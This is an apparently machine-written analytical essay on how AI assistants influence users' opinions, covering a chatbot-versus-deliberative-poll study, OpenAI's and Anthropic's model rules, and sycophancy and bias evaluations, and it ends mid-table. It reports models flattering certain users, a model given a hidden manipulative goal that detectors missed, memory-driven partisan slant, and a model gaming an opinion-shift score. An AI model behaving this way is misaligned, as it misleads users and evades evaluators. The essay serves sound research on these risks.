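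### The experiment with six chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls, which together had 2,460 participants. Three of the polls were part of the America in One Room series and covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The fourth, the Meta Community Forum, was about how chatbots should behave and supplied more than half the proposals.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic, talked to a chatbot and rated the proposals again. Each person talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. In the policy discussions, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, so the experiment tested their ordinary behaviour rather than an attempt at neutrality.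 These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

| | America in One Room questions | Meta Community Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual movement after discussing the topic (0 to 10 scale) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Said the chat had changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Association with opinion shifts in the polls, after discussing the topic | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| The same association after discussing travel | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |

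The first row counts movement in either direction. To study direction, Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average net change after the chats with its net change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to do better after the chats.

The travel group showed no such association, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the association came from discussing the topic. They are probably right, but this control group was only a third as large, so its averages were about 1.7 times as noisy and an association of the same strength would have been harder to detect. A more direct test would subtract the travel group's shift on each proposal from the shift among people who discussed the topic, then compare the difference with the polls.

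The six models had similar effects on users' opinions, but users rated them quite differently. DeepSeek did well on accuracy, persuasiveness and enjoyment, while GPT-5 scored significantly lower on most measures. As in the experiment on personal and social values, how much people liked a chatbot was a poor guide to its influence.

### What a correlation can miss

A high correlation with the polls doesn't guarantee that a chatbot moves people in the same direction. Suppose a poll covers five proposals, and two chatbots produce these average changes:

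| Proposal | Poll | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | -0.5 | -0.25 | +0.75 |
| 5 | -1.0 | -0.5 | +0.5 |

The opinion changes produced by chatbots X and Y both have a correlation of exactly 1 with those in the poll. X moves people half as far as the poll did, always in the same direction. Y makes people more favourable to every proposal, including the two that poll participants turned against. A chatbot that put a positive slant on every proposal could easily produce Y's results. Researchers should therefore also report how often the chatbot and the poll move opinion in the same direction, and how much their changes differ.

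### Why opinions spread out

Averages also don't show whether opinions became more spread out, as the example of assistants A, B and C illustrated. After the chats, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 points on the America in One Room questions and 0.10 on the Meta questions, whereas in the polls it had fallen by 0.13. The rise was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it didn't differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that discussing policy with a chatbot makes people's opinions diverge.

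The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). In the chats it rose by 0.03, which could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the reason. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives Democrats and Republicans little reason to move toward each other. It's also possible that the models argued fairly but people respond differently when another person disagrees with them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

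The polls' effect on the spread of opinion is uncertain. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large polls run with Meta, one of which Hewitt and colleagues used. People who only answered the surveys consistently moved closer together the second time. Those who deliberated moved closer on some questions and further apart on others. Some of the 0.13-point fall in spread may therefore come from asking people twice. There is stronger evidence that deliberation narrowed the gap between the parties, at least in the 2019 Dallas poll, where the control group's opinions barely changed.

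Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people swapped places. Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of people and compares who was more in favour before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order - pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If they end at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, everyone has moved toward the middle, but all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1. If they end at 4.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 5.5, two of the six pairs have reversed and τ is 0.33. The final mean and spread are the same in both cases.

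Deliberation led to a lower τ than only answering surveys did on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other. This would be expected if people were reconsidering their views individually, though careless answers would also lower τ. In the chatbot experiment, τ could help show whether opinions spread out because users came to hold their initial views more strongly or because many of them changed position relative to one another.

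### Whether discussion has a direction of its own

A deliberative poll is a poor standard if discussion pushes people in a predictable direction regardless of the arguments. Sunstein (2000) argues in *Deliberative Trouble?* that this often happens through group polarization, in which members of a group end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward.

Sunstein gives two main reasons why people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking together. If eight of ten people favour gun control, the group will hear mostly arguments for it, and many of those will be new to at least some members. People also want others to think well of them, so they adjust their views toward what the group seems to approve of. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, looked for this shift in 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city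 in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three, and the conservatives more conservative.

Fishkin and Luskin reply that only about half the groups in deliberative polls polarize. They point out that the groups reach no verdict, hear balanced arguments and give their final opinions in secret. Secrecy is probably the least important of these protections, since Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, found that like-minded groups became more extreme even in anonymous answers. Mixing people with different views probably matters more. In Google DeepMind's experiment, views became more extreme in one-sided groups but hardly changed in mixed ones. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*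 found no sign of the polarization Sunstein describes at town halls where organisers assigned people to tables at random.

The largest test is *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin. It covers 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, from 21 polls. The group's average position moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of cases. Overall, group averages moved 0.022 toward the middle on a scale from 0 to 1.

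These results are strong evidence against routine group polarization in deliberative polls, but they don't show that the polls are neutral between left and right. Suppose a slanted briefing moved every group toward accepting more refugees. Groups that favoured refugees would become more extreme, and groups that opposed them would become more moderate. If there were equal numbers of each, exactly half would polarize, and the slant would not show up in the polarization rate.

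Sunstein agrees that deliberative polls differ from ordinary group discussion, but he identifies another predictable effect. Balanced materials give a small minority as much space as a large majority, so they should shrink large majorities, "pressing both sides closer to 50% representation". A proposal with 80% support may therefore lose support in even-handed discussion, whatever its merits. Balance alone can't explain the result of a British poll on crime, in which the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, because the majority fell well below half.

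This could partly explain why the chatbots matched the polls. A chatbot that lists the pros and cons of each proposal also gives the less popular side a larger share of attention than its share of supporters, so it might weaken support for the same proposals as a poll. Hewitt and colleagues found that the association held among people with similar starting opinions, but they could check this only for the questions about chatbots because the political polls had not published the necessary results.

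### Whether polls favour one side

The legal scholar Richard Posner suspected that many supporters of deliberation really want particular political outcomes. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) examined 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly during deliberative polls, to see whether the changes favored a political direction. Participants tended to become more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist, thinking more about other countries, equality and shared welfare.

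The format of deliberative polls may lead people to value equality and the common good more, since they spend a weekend taking equal turns and discussing what is good for the country. In Rahman and colleagues' study, discussing personal dilemmas with chatbots seems to have had the reverse effect, making achievement more important to participants. However, the evidence about polls is limited because the sample left out every statement on which opinion had not changed, and the clearest shifts were on questions of fact, where participants may simply have learned something.

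The Dallas poll moved opinion both left and right. Republicans' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democrats became more opposed to the idea. But Democrats' support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, and their support for "baby bonds", a government fund for each newborn to spend at 18, fell from 62% to 21%. Democrats had raised concerns about the cost of some of these policies. Baby bonds are among the 65 proposals in the chatbot experiment, so to match the poll on that question, a chatbot would have to reduce support for a progressive policy.

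### When matching a poll is the wrong result

Even a carefully checked briefing leaves things out, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that the experts who choose its contents can't do so from a "view from nowhere". People may therefore accept a deliberative poll as a fair standard, but it isn't neutral, and some may reject it. Hewitt and colleagues note that its ideals come from Western liberal democracy, and all their data come from Americans.

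Another poll on the same question might also come out differently. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average change among 523 participants has a 95% margin of error of about 0.26 points. This margin accounts only for chance differences in who took part. Everyone in a poll reads the same briefing, and a different briefing could shift the result by more than that.

A chatbot can change opinions as much as a deliberative poll does, but for bad reasons. For example, poll participants might turn against baby bonds after learning what the policy would cost, while a chatbot's users turn against it because the chatbot made up a much higher figure. The average change in opinion could be the same in both groups. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also testing whether a chatbot leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints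 fairly.

People in deliberative polls may also respond to different things than chatbot users do. Goyal and colleagues analysed 6,232 statements from another American deliberative event. Groups whose members expressed more support for a proposal moved further toward it, especially when speakers backed up their opinions with examples and other justification. New information was not linked to a comparable shift. The researchers didn't control what anyone said, so neither finding proves a cause. Chatbots, by contrast, seem to persuade largely by supplying many facts.

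A chatbot's influence on opinion should sometimes differ from a deliberative poll's, because new evidence may have appeared since the poll or the chatbot may answer a question that the expert panel missed. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant information had changed too much since the last poll. They recommend investigating each large difference separately, particularly if it benefits the company that made the model. For example, one proposal put to poll participants would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. If poll participants became less supportive of it while a chatbot's users became more supportive, the developer would need to explain the difference.

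No deliberative poll covers whether one particular person should move to another city. To apply the method to personal decisions, researchers would need another process that people trust. For the PSA test, they could compare men who talked to a chatbot with men who used a well-made decision aid. For the job offer, they might recruit many people with similar offers and have some of them talk to a small group that includes both people who moved for work and people who turned such jobs down. The researchers would still have to decide whom to invite to that group.

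### Why the score is not a training target

Hewitt and colleagues propose the test as a check on finished models and don't want developers to train models to maximize the score. A correlation near zero would concern them, and a negative one even more, but they don't consider a correlation of 1 ideal. A model would score lower if it informed people better than a poll does, and it could score higher through conversations that don't resemble deliberation. They plan to screen new releases with simulated users.

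Training on the score would also create a new problem, because developers can look up how opinion moved in past polls. A model could most easily score well by learning those results and arguing for whatever the participants came to favour. Its users would then move in the direction the score rewards without having weighed the arguments that persuaded the participants.

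## What developers' rules say about guiding users' thinking

Developers who decide against training a model on a score still have to tell it what to do when someone is making up their mind. OpenAI publishes its instructions in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes its own in a constitution for its model Claude. Forethought, a research organisation, has drafted a passage on advice that either company could adopt.

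### OpenAI's rules since 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first Model Spec, from 2024, along with assuming an objective point of view. The two can conflict, since someone who believes that a herb cures cancer may change their mind on hearing an objective account of the evidence. The word "try" eases the conflict a little, because it limits the rule to deliberate attempts to change minds. But good intentions don't make a policy neutral, as Patten argued about governments.

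One reader who commented on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* wanted a different rule, under which a model would support people's decisions and avoid persuading them where possible, but be open about what it thinks and say when it is being persuasive. The reader called it a "cheap hack" to write a persuasive case and then add "but believe what you want!"

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", which is close to the definition of a boost. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. Users may ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't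 infer such a request from what they seem to hope to hear.

OpenAI's new Model Spec also covers users who might think differently after some reflection, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or might have deeper commitments that the harder choice would serve better. The model can raise such points, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

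OpenAI explained some of the reasoning seven months earlier in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It says that if they obeyed or ignored instructions according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

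Truthfulness and objectivity were defaults that only an explicit instruction could change, which was meant to make any departure from them visible. Users can see the instructions they give themselves, but developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also give them, and users may never see those. A company that sells supplements could tell its chatbot to take a favourable view of herbal medicine, within OpenAI's safety limits, and a customer might mistake the result for the model's ordinary judgement. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

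OpenAI (2025) also made a broader commitment in an earlier version of the Spec, promising not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that this commitment did not change in 2026. It clearly covers a government that uses chatbots to mislead voters. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that tilts millions of users toward the same answer without anyone intending it, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment may have done.

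### An adviser with views of its own

In Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (17 April 2026), the author expects people to rely on AI advice for increasingly important decisions and thinks it would be good for assistants to have some drive to benefit society as well as the user. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions "very tentative".

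Under the draft, an assistant is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It asks clarifying questions, points out options the user has missed and mentions biases that anyone in their position might have. If the decision is unusually serious, it may ask whether the user should be making it quickly, alone or with so little information. But it shouldn't make a habit of this. If the question is clear and the assistant knows enough, it should answer.

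The draft tells the assistant not to push users toward any view, but also that it has its own view of what is good for them and for society. Forethought tries to reconcile the two through openness. In one of its scenarios, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. In the ideal reply, the assistant recommends bills on those criteria, then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic preparedness bill that would win few votes but could matter enormously. The aide can see that this suggestion goes beyond the question and can ignore it.

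A model could probably follow both OpenAI's rule and Forethought's much of the time. In one of the examples in OpenAI's Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that begins with ethical questions violates the Spec. That reply makes the user deal with the ethics before getting any help, whereas Forethought's assistant helps first and adds its point afterwards. The two rules still differ on how often a model should bring up a social benefit that nobody asked about.

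Openness solves less of the problem when an assistant makes the same point to everyone. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a product manager at a bank who feels restless asks about other careers. In the ideal reply, the assistant suggests, among other possible motives, that they may want their work to be more "meaningful or impactful". One person can easily reject that suggestion, but if an assistant makes it to a million restless employees, it might move a noticeable number of them toward charities and public service without recommending anything. Forethought might welcome that shift, but the assistant's designers would still have chosen its direction.

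Anthropic's constitution began in May 2023 as a list of principles taken from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. In a later version, published on 22 January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage users' independent thinking and to be reticent about its own opinions on contested political questions. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Relying on character may work better than rules in cases the rules' writers didn't foresee, but it leaves more to the model's judgement and is harder for outsiders to check.

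### A patient who wants to stop treatment

Suppose a woman has had surgery for early breast cancer and two of six planned rounds of chemotherapy. Each round leaves her sick for days. A friend with the same diagnosis gave up chemotherapy, took a mushroom extract and is well ten years later. The woman is inclined to do the same. She asks an assistant to help her think it through, but doesn't ask what it would do.

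Suppose also that 90 of 100 patients like her would be alive in ten years if they finished chemotherapy, and 80 if they stopped. Nobody has tested the extract in a trial. The table applies OpenAI's and Forethought's general rules to her case.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Forethought's draft, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Check whether she would still want to stop after more thought | Ask why she wants to stop, and whether she sees only two options |
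| Informing | Describe the evidence objectively, even if she hopes to hear something else | Do the same, and suggest that a choice this serious may need more time or other people |
| Disagreeing | Point out serious consequences she may have overlooked | Say so directly, give the reason and move on |
| Holding back | Don't treat what she might decide on reflection as her decision | Don't lecture, and help with what she decides unless it breaches safety rules |

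Asking first is useful because what she needs to know depends on her reasons. If she wants to stop because of the sickness, her doctors may be able to change her anti-nausea drugs or adjust the dose, and she may not have to choose between the chemotherapy and the extract. If she thinks the extract works as well as chemotherapy, she needs the evidence. If she understands the figures but would rather accept a lower chance of survival than four more rounds, she may not be making a mistake.

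Her request for help thinking is no reason to withhold the figures, because she can't think the decision through without knowing that stopping would lower her chance of being alive in ten years from 90% to 80%. Under OpenAI's rule on objectivity, the assistant also shouldn't describe the extract more favourably just because she likes it. It could write the best case for stopping if she explicitly asked for one, but she hasn't.

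It is harder to say whether the assistant should tell her that stopping would be a mistake. Forethought wants assistants to disagree more readily when the stakes are high, so its draft probably supports saying so. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's Spec covers raising considerations and helping the user reflect, but not giving a verdict. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks OpenAI wants the model to warn people who are being foolish and then let them be foolish. An assistant could give that warning by saying "If a hundred patients like you stopped, about ten more of them would die, and there is no good evidence that the extract would save any of those ten." That is blunt, but it leaves her to decide how much the sickness matters.

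Anthropic's guidance on political reticence gives Claude no reason to be vague with a user about whether a mushroom extract works, since that is a medical question. To encourage her to think for herself, Claude could show her where the figures come from and suggest questions for her doctor.

Both OpenAI and Forethought rely on a prediction about the user, which could lead the assistant to steer her. OpenAI's model considers how she might respond to more information. Forethought suggests asking, "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" If the assistant predicted that she would regret stopping treatment, then asked only about her children, her plans and her fear of the cancer returning, it would be choosing questions that lead to the answer it predicted, much as a counsellor does in motivational interviewing. To test its prediction fairly, it would also have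 to ask what the next four rounds would be like for her.

Hindsight is a poor guide in a single case too, because eight in ten patients who stopped would be alive ten years later, and many of them might resent having been warned. A better test is whether a patient who knew the figures but not her own outcome would want the assistant to mention them, and almost anyone would.

If she decides to stop and asks for help writing to her oncologist, Forethought's assistant would write the letter, presumably without objecting again, since under the draft it should state its view and move on. It is less clear whether the assistant would help her replace chemotherapy with large doses of the extract, because the draft makes an exception for whatever the developer's safety rules prohibit and doesn't set out those rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have "overdetermined answers"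 and so give little help with difficult cases. Refusing an unpleasant but probably effective treatment is a difficult case, unlike regretting an angry email.

### When balance misleads

People who favour frank advice can point out that an even-handed answer may leave the patient with a false belief. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparably well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Critics of journalism have long used the term for reports on climate change that give scientists and sceptics equal time.

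An assistant might offer the woman a list with "chemotherapy improves survival" on one side and "some patients recover with the extract" on the other. Both statements are true, and each takes up one line. But her friend's recovery is very weak evidence, because most patients who stop chemotherapy survive anyway.

Bayesian reasoning shows how weak. Say the woman starts with a 10% belief that the extract is as good as finishing chemotherapy, and that otherwise it does nothing. If it is as good, her friend had a 90% chance of surviving. If it does nothing, the chance was 80%. The recovery should therefore multiply the odds by 90/80, or 1.125:

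1/9 × 1.125 = 1/8

Odds of 1 to 8 correspond to a probability of about 11%. The story should have raised her belief by one percentage point, and probably by less, since a friend who had died could not have recommended the extract. A list that gives the story as much space as the survival figures makes it look far more important than it is.

The woman's decision, like the job-seeker's, involves both a question of fact and a question of values. The assistant can describe the evidence on the extract as one-sided and still consider fairly both answers to whether a better chance of survival is worth more days of sickness.

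However, an adviser can easily mistake a value judgement for an error. In another of Forethought's scenarios, an OpenAI executive has to divide computing power between teams. In the ideal reply, the assistant leans toward giving more to alignment, the research meant to make AI systems behave as intended, and admits that this is partly because of the possible benefits to society. The executive dismisses the alignment team's worries as science fiction and asks how to justify a small allocation. The assistant notes that many experts take the risks seriously, then helps. Forethought tells assistants to be more willing to disagree based on "uncontroversial principles". Caring about the common good may be uncontroversial, but it is not obvious how much computing power a company should therefore give its alignment team.

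### One adviser for millions of people

The argument for holding back is that an assistant repeats its mistakes across users. Suppose 100,000 patients ask about a remedy, and any adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong about it. If 1,000 doctors advise 100 patients each and make their mistakes independently, about 50 doctors will be wrong and about 5,000 patients will get bad advice, nearly always between 3,600 and 6,400. If one assistant gives all the patients the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all 100,000 do.

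The expected number is 5,000 in both cases, but the assistant's mistake is harder to discover. If a doctor is wrong, a patient who consults a second doctor will probably hear a different opinion, whereas a second chat with the same assistant will probably repeat the mistake. Doctors would also have few correctly advised patients to compare with the others.

This is a good reason for an assistant to show its evidence, say how sure it is and encourage people to check with someone else. It is a weaker reason for keeping quiet, because a rule of silence also applies to everyone at once. Suppose the extract is useless and 10,000 of the patients are about to give up chemotherapy for it. An assistant that withholds the survival figures leaves all 10,000 without that information. If telling them persuaded half to continue chemotherapy, about 500 more people would be alive ten years later, assuming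 the 90% and 80% figures applied to them. That would be a large shift in one direction, but it would come from the balance of evidence.

The case for restraint is much stronger on questions of value. If an assistant told every patient that survival matters more than comfort, or the reverse, it would impose one priority on people who reasonably differ, and no later trial could show it was wrong. So the strength of the evidence and the kind of question should both affect how firmly an assistant speaks. Having many users is another reason for caution, but it shouldn't be the only consideration.

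### Approximating neutrality in politics

Political questions combine facts and values that an assistant often can't separate. Whether public insurance should pay for herbal remedies, for example, depends on how well they work, how much freedom patients should have to choose, and who should bear the cost. Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible on political questions. They point out that training data, algorithms and the way people use a system all introduce bias, and that people disagree about what neutrality would be. They describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality, which apply at three levels.

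Four of these approaches concern a single reply. The system can refuse to answer, avoid the political part of the question, present the range of reasonable views, or give a slanted answer and disclose the slant. If a user asks about paying for herbal remedies, an assistant that avoids the political part might describe which treatments insurance covers now. That answer puts little pressure on the user's opinion, but it treats the current law as the starting point and is little help to a voter who wants to know whether the law should change. Presenting several views is more useful, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. The assistant would create false balance by including the claim that herbs cure most cancers, but it would take a side if it left out the view that adults should be free to spend their insurance money as they like.

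Three more techniques concern the system as a whole. Two of them are treating questions from different political sides consistently and publishing what is known about the system's biases. Consistent treatment would stop an assistant from raising objections only with supporters of public funding, a bias that no single conversation reveals. People can allow for a disclosed bias only if they read the disclosure and know how large the bias is.

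The last technique is to use a variety of AI systems with different outlooks, so that no single one has too much influence. This addresses the worry about scale. If ten assistants each advised 10,000 of the patients and made their mistakes independently, the chance that all 100,000 would get bad advice would fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in ten trillion.

Assistants from different companies don't seem to be very independent of each other. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Hewitt and colleagues, models from competing developers had similar effects on users. The models may have learned from much of the same text, or people may respond in similar ways to any fluent chatbot. So a user who gets the same answer from three assistants has learned less than they would from three people who had reached it separately.

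## Training an assistant to deepen thought without pushing a view

A developer's written rules shape an assistant only if training rewards replies that follow them. Much of that reward has come from people's ratings. Developers ask people which of several replies they prefer, then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices and score the assistant's replies. If people prefer replies that do their thinking for them, the assistant will learn to write such replies.

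### What users and preference models favour

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 to see how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. On a test set that people also labelled, the model's ratings were within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

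For value judgements, a rating of "none" means the assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, while "moderate" means the user regularly asks the assistant to settle what is right or wrong. Each kind of severe rating appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with under 1% of those about software, so the problem is concentrated in decisions like whether to move away from a partner's friends.

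The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations rated moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had evidently acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, since many of them expressed regret. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

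These ratings don't prove that people like losing control of a decision. Most users never press either button, and those who do rate the whole conversation, which may also have been warm, quick or useful. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left them to answer the question themselves.

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times. They then picked the answers scored highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. These answers were about as likely to take over as answers picked at random. So selecting by this model's scores neither noticeably increased taking over, as the thumbs data might suggest it would, nor reduced it. However, choosing the best of 32 answers selects for high scores much less strongly than a full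 course of training does.

Some of the replies that counted as taking over were direct answers to someone who had asked for a moral verdict, which Forethought's adviser would sometimes give. The AI grader was also inconsistent. When two replies gave identical advice, it sometimes passed only one of them, just because that reply added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer who used that grader in training would probably get an assistant that gives the same verdicts and adds the phrase.

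### Statements invite more agreement than questions

Sycophancy depends partly on how users word their messages. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They also turned each question into ten statements that answered it yes or no with varying certainty, from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 questions and statements, and two of those models graded the responses for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults.

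Sycophancy was almost absent from answers to questions and 24 percentage points higher in answers to statements. It rose with the user's certainty, and was higher for statements phrased as "I believe" than as "the user believes". This is a problem for an assistant meant to deepen thought, because the people who sound most certain may have the most to gain from hearing the other side.

Sycophancy fell most when a separate model turned the user's statement into a question and passed on only the question. This lowered it by 1.68 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, compared with 0.97 when the answering model rephrased the statement before answering and 0.62 when it was told not to be sycophantic. Using a separate model probably works best because the answering model's input no longer includes how certain the user was. If our job-seeker wrote "I'm convinced I should take this job",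 the assistant would answer the question "Should I take this job?"

Direct instructions can also backfire. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy made a Llama model agree with users more and two Claude models disagree with them more. An assistant that disagrees with everyone still steers people, because it pushes them away from the views they already hold.

Dubois and colleagues tested single replies to artificial messages, so rephrasing might work less well over a long conversation in which the user keeps returning to their own view. They also analyzed only the text of the replies and didn't measure how it affected people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) did, and found that when an AI system selects information to suit a person's hypothesis, the person becomes more confident in that hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth.

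### What tests of even-handedness measure

Anthropic tests political balance with pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of stricter immigration rules and an essay against them. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. An AI grader compares the two replies in each pair. For arguments, the grading criteria cover the quality of the evidence and the persuasiveness of the writing. Anthropic also trains Claude toward even-handedness as a character trait.

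On 14 October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran 36 of its own mirror-prompt pairs through Sonnet and Haiku, and a grader from another company judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of 92%.

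The score also depends on the grader. When Anthropic had both Claude and GPT-5 grade a sample, the two models sometimes disagreed. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether both replies had comparable substance and presentation.

OpenAI's October 2025 test for political bias checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating their language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Particle News' *OpenAI says GPT-5 cuts political bias by 30% in internal tests* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five political standpoints. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that the prompts were all in American English.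 The test also left out answers that used web search.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, up to 1% of political replies could be biased without contradicting that estimate.

Outside researchers have also found broadly balanced text. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. The texts favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle, though Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. However, the political middle in Sweden is quite different from the middle in Texas, so text that is balanced in one place may not be balanced in the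 other.

### Why balanced text can still shift opinion

Most of these tests use prompts that aren't tied to a particular user, but an assistant with memory may have a great deal of information about the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without being given the memory setting. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

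ChatGPT recommended a particular vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant in its answers seemed to come from what they emphasized. An average over all users would hide this slant, because answers to Democrats and Republicans shifted in opposite directions.

Giving every user the same perfectly balanced text could still move average opinion, as Sunstein expects the balanced materials in deliberative polls to do. If most voters have rarely heard the case against a higher minimum wage, a reply that gives each side 200 equally well-written words will probably lower support for the increase, but we can't tell by how much from the text alone. Paired prompts are an even less direct measure of how users' opinions change, because a person who asks for an essay on one side never sees the other essay.

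AI graders also predict poorly how much a text will change someone's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. For some participants, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the conversations with nine existing measures of manipulation, dishonesty and persuasiveness. Eight had no detectable relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

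### An illustrative training objective

A developer who cares about outcomes could build them into the reward. The formula below is only an illustration of what that would involve, not a method that any developer is known to use:

reward = depth gain - λ × sum over issues of (assistant's shift - briefing's shift)²

Depth gain is how much more deeply the assistant's users deliberate than a control group that gets no help. Researchers might measure it by counting the relevant considerations that people can explain afterwards. The assistant's shift is the directional shift among its users on one issue, compared with the same control group. The briefing's shift is the directional shift among people who instead read a balanced briefing checked by experts from opposing sides. A developer could use deliberative poll results in place of the briefing, but a briefing is cheaper and works for more subjects.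 λ sets how much depth gain a given amount of unexplained shift cancels out.

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on three issues, with every figure in standard deviations and positive numbers meaning more support.

| Issue | Assistant's shift | Briefing's shift | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
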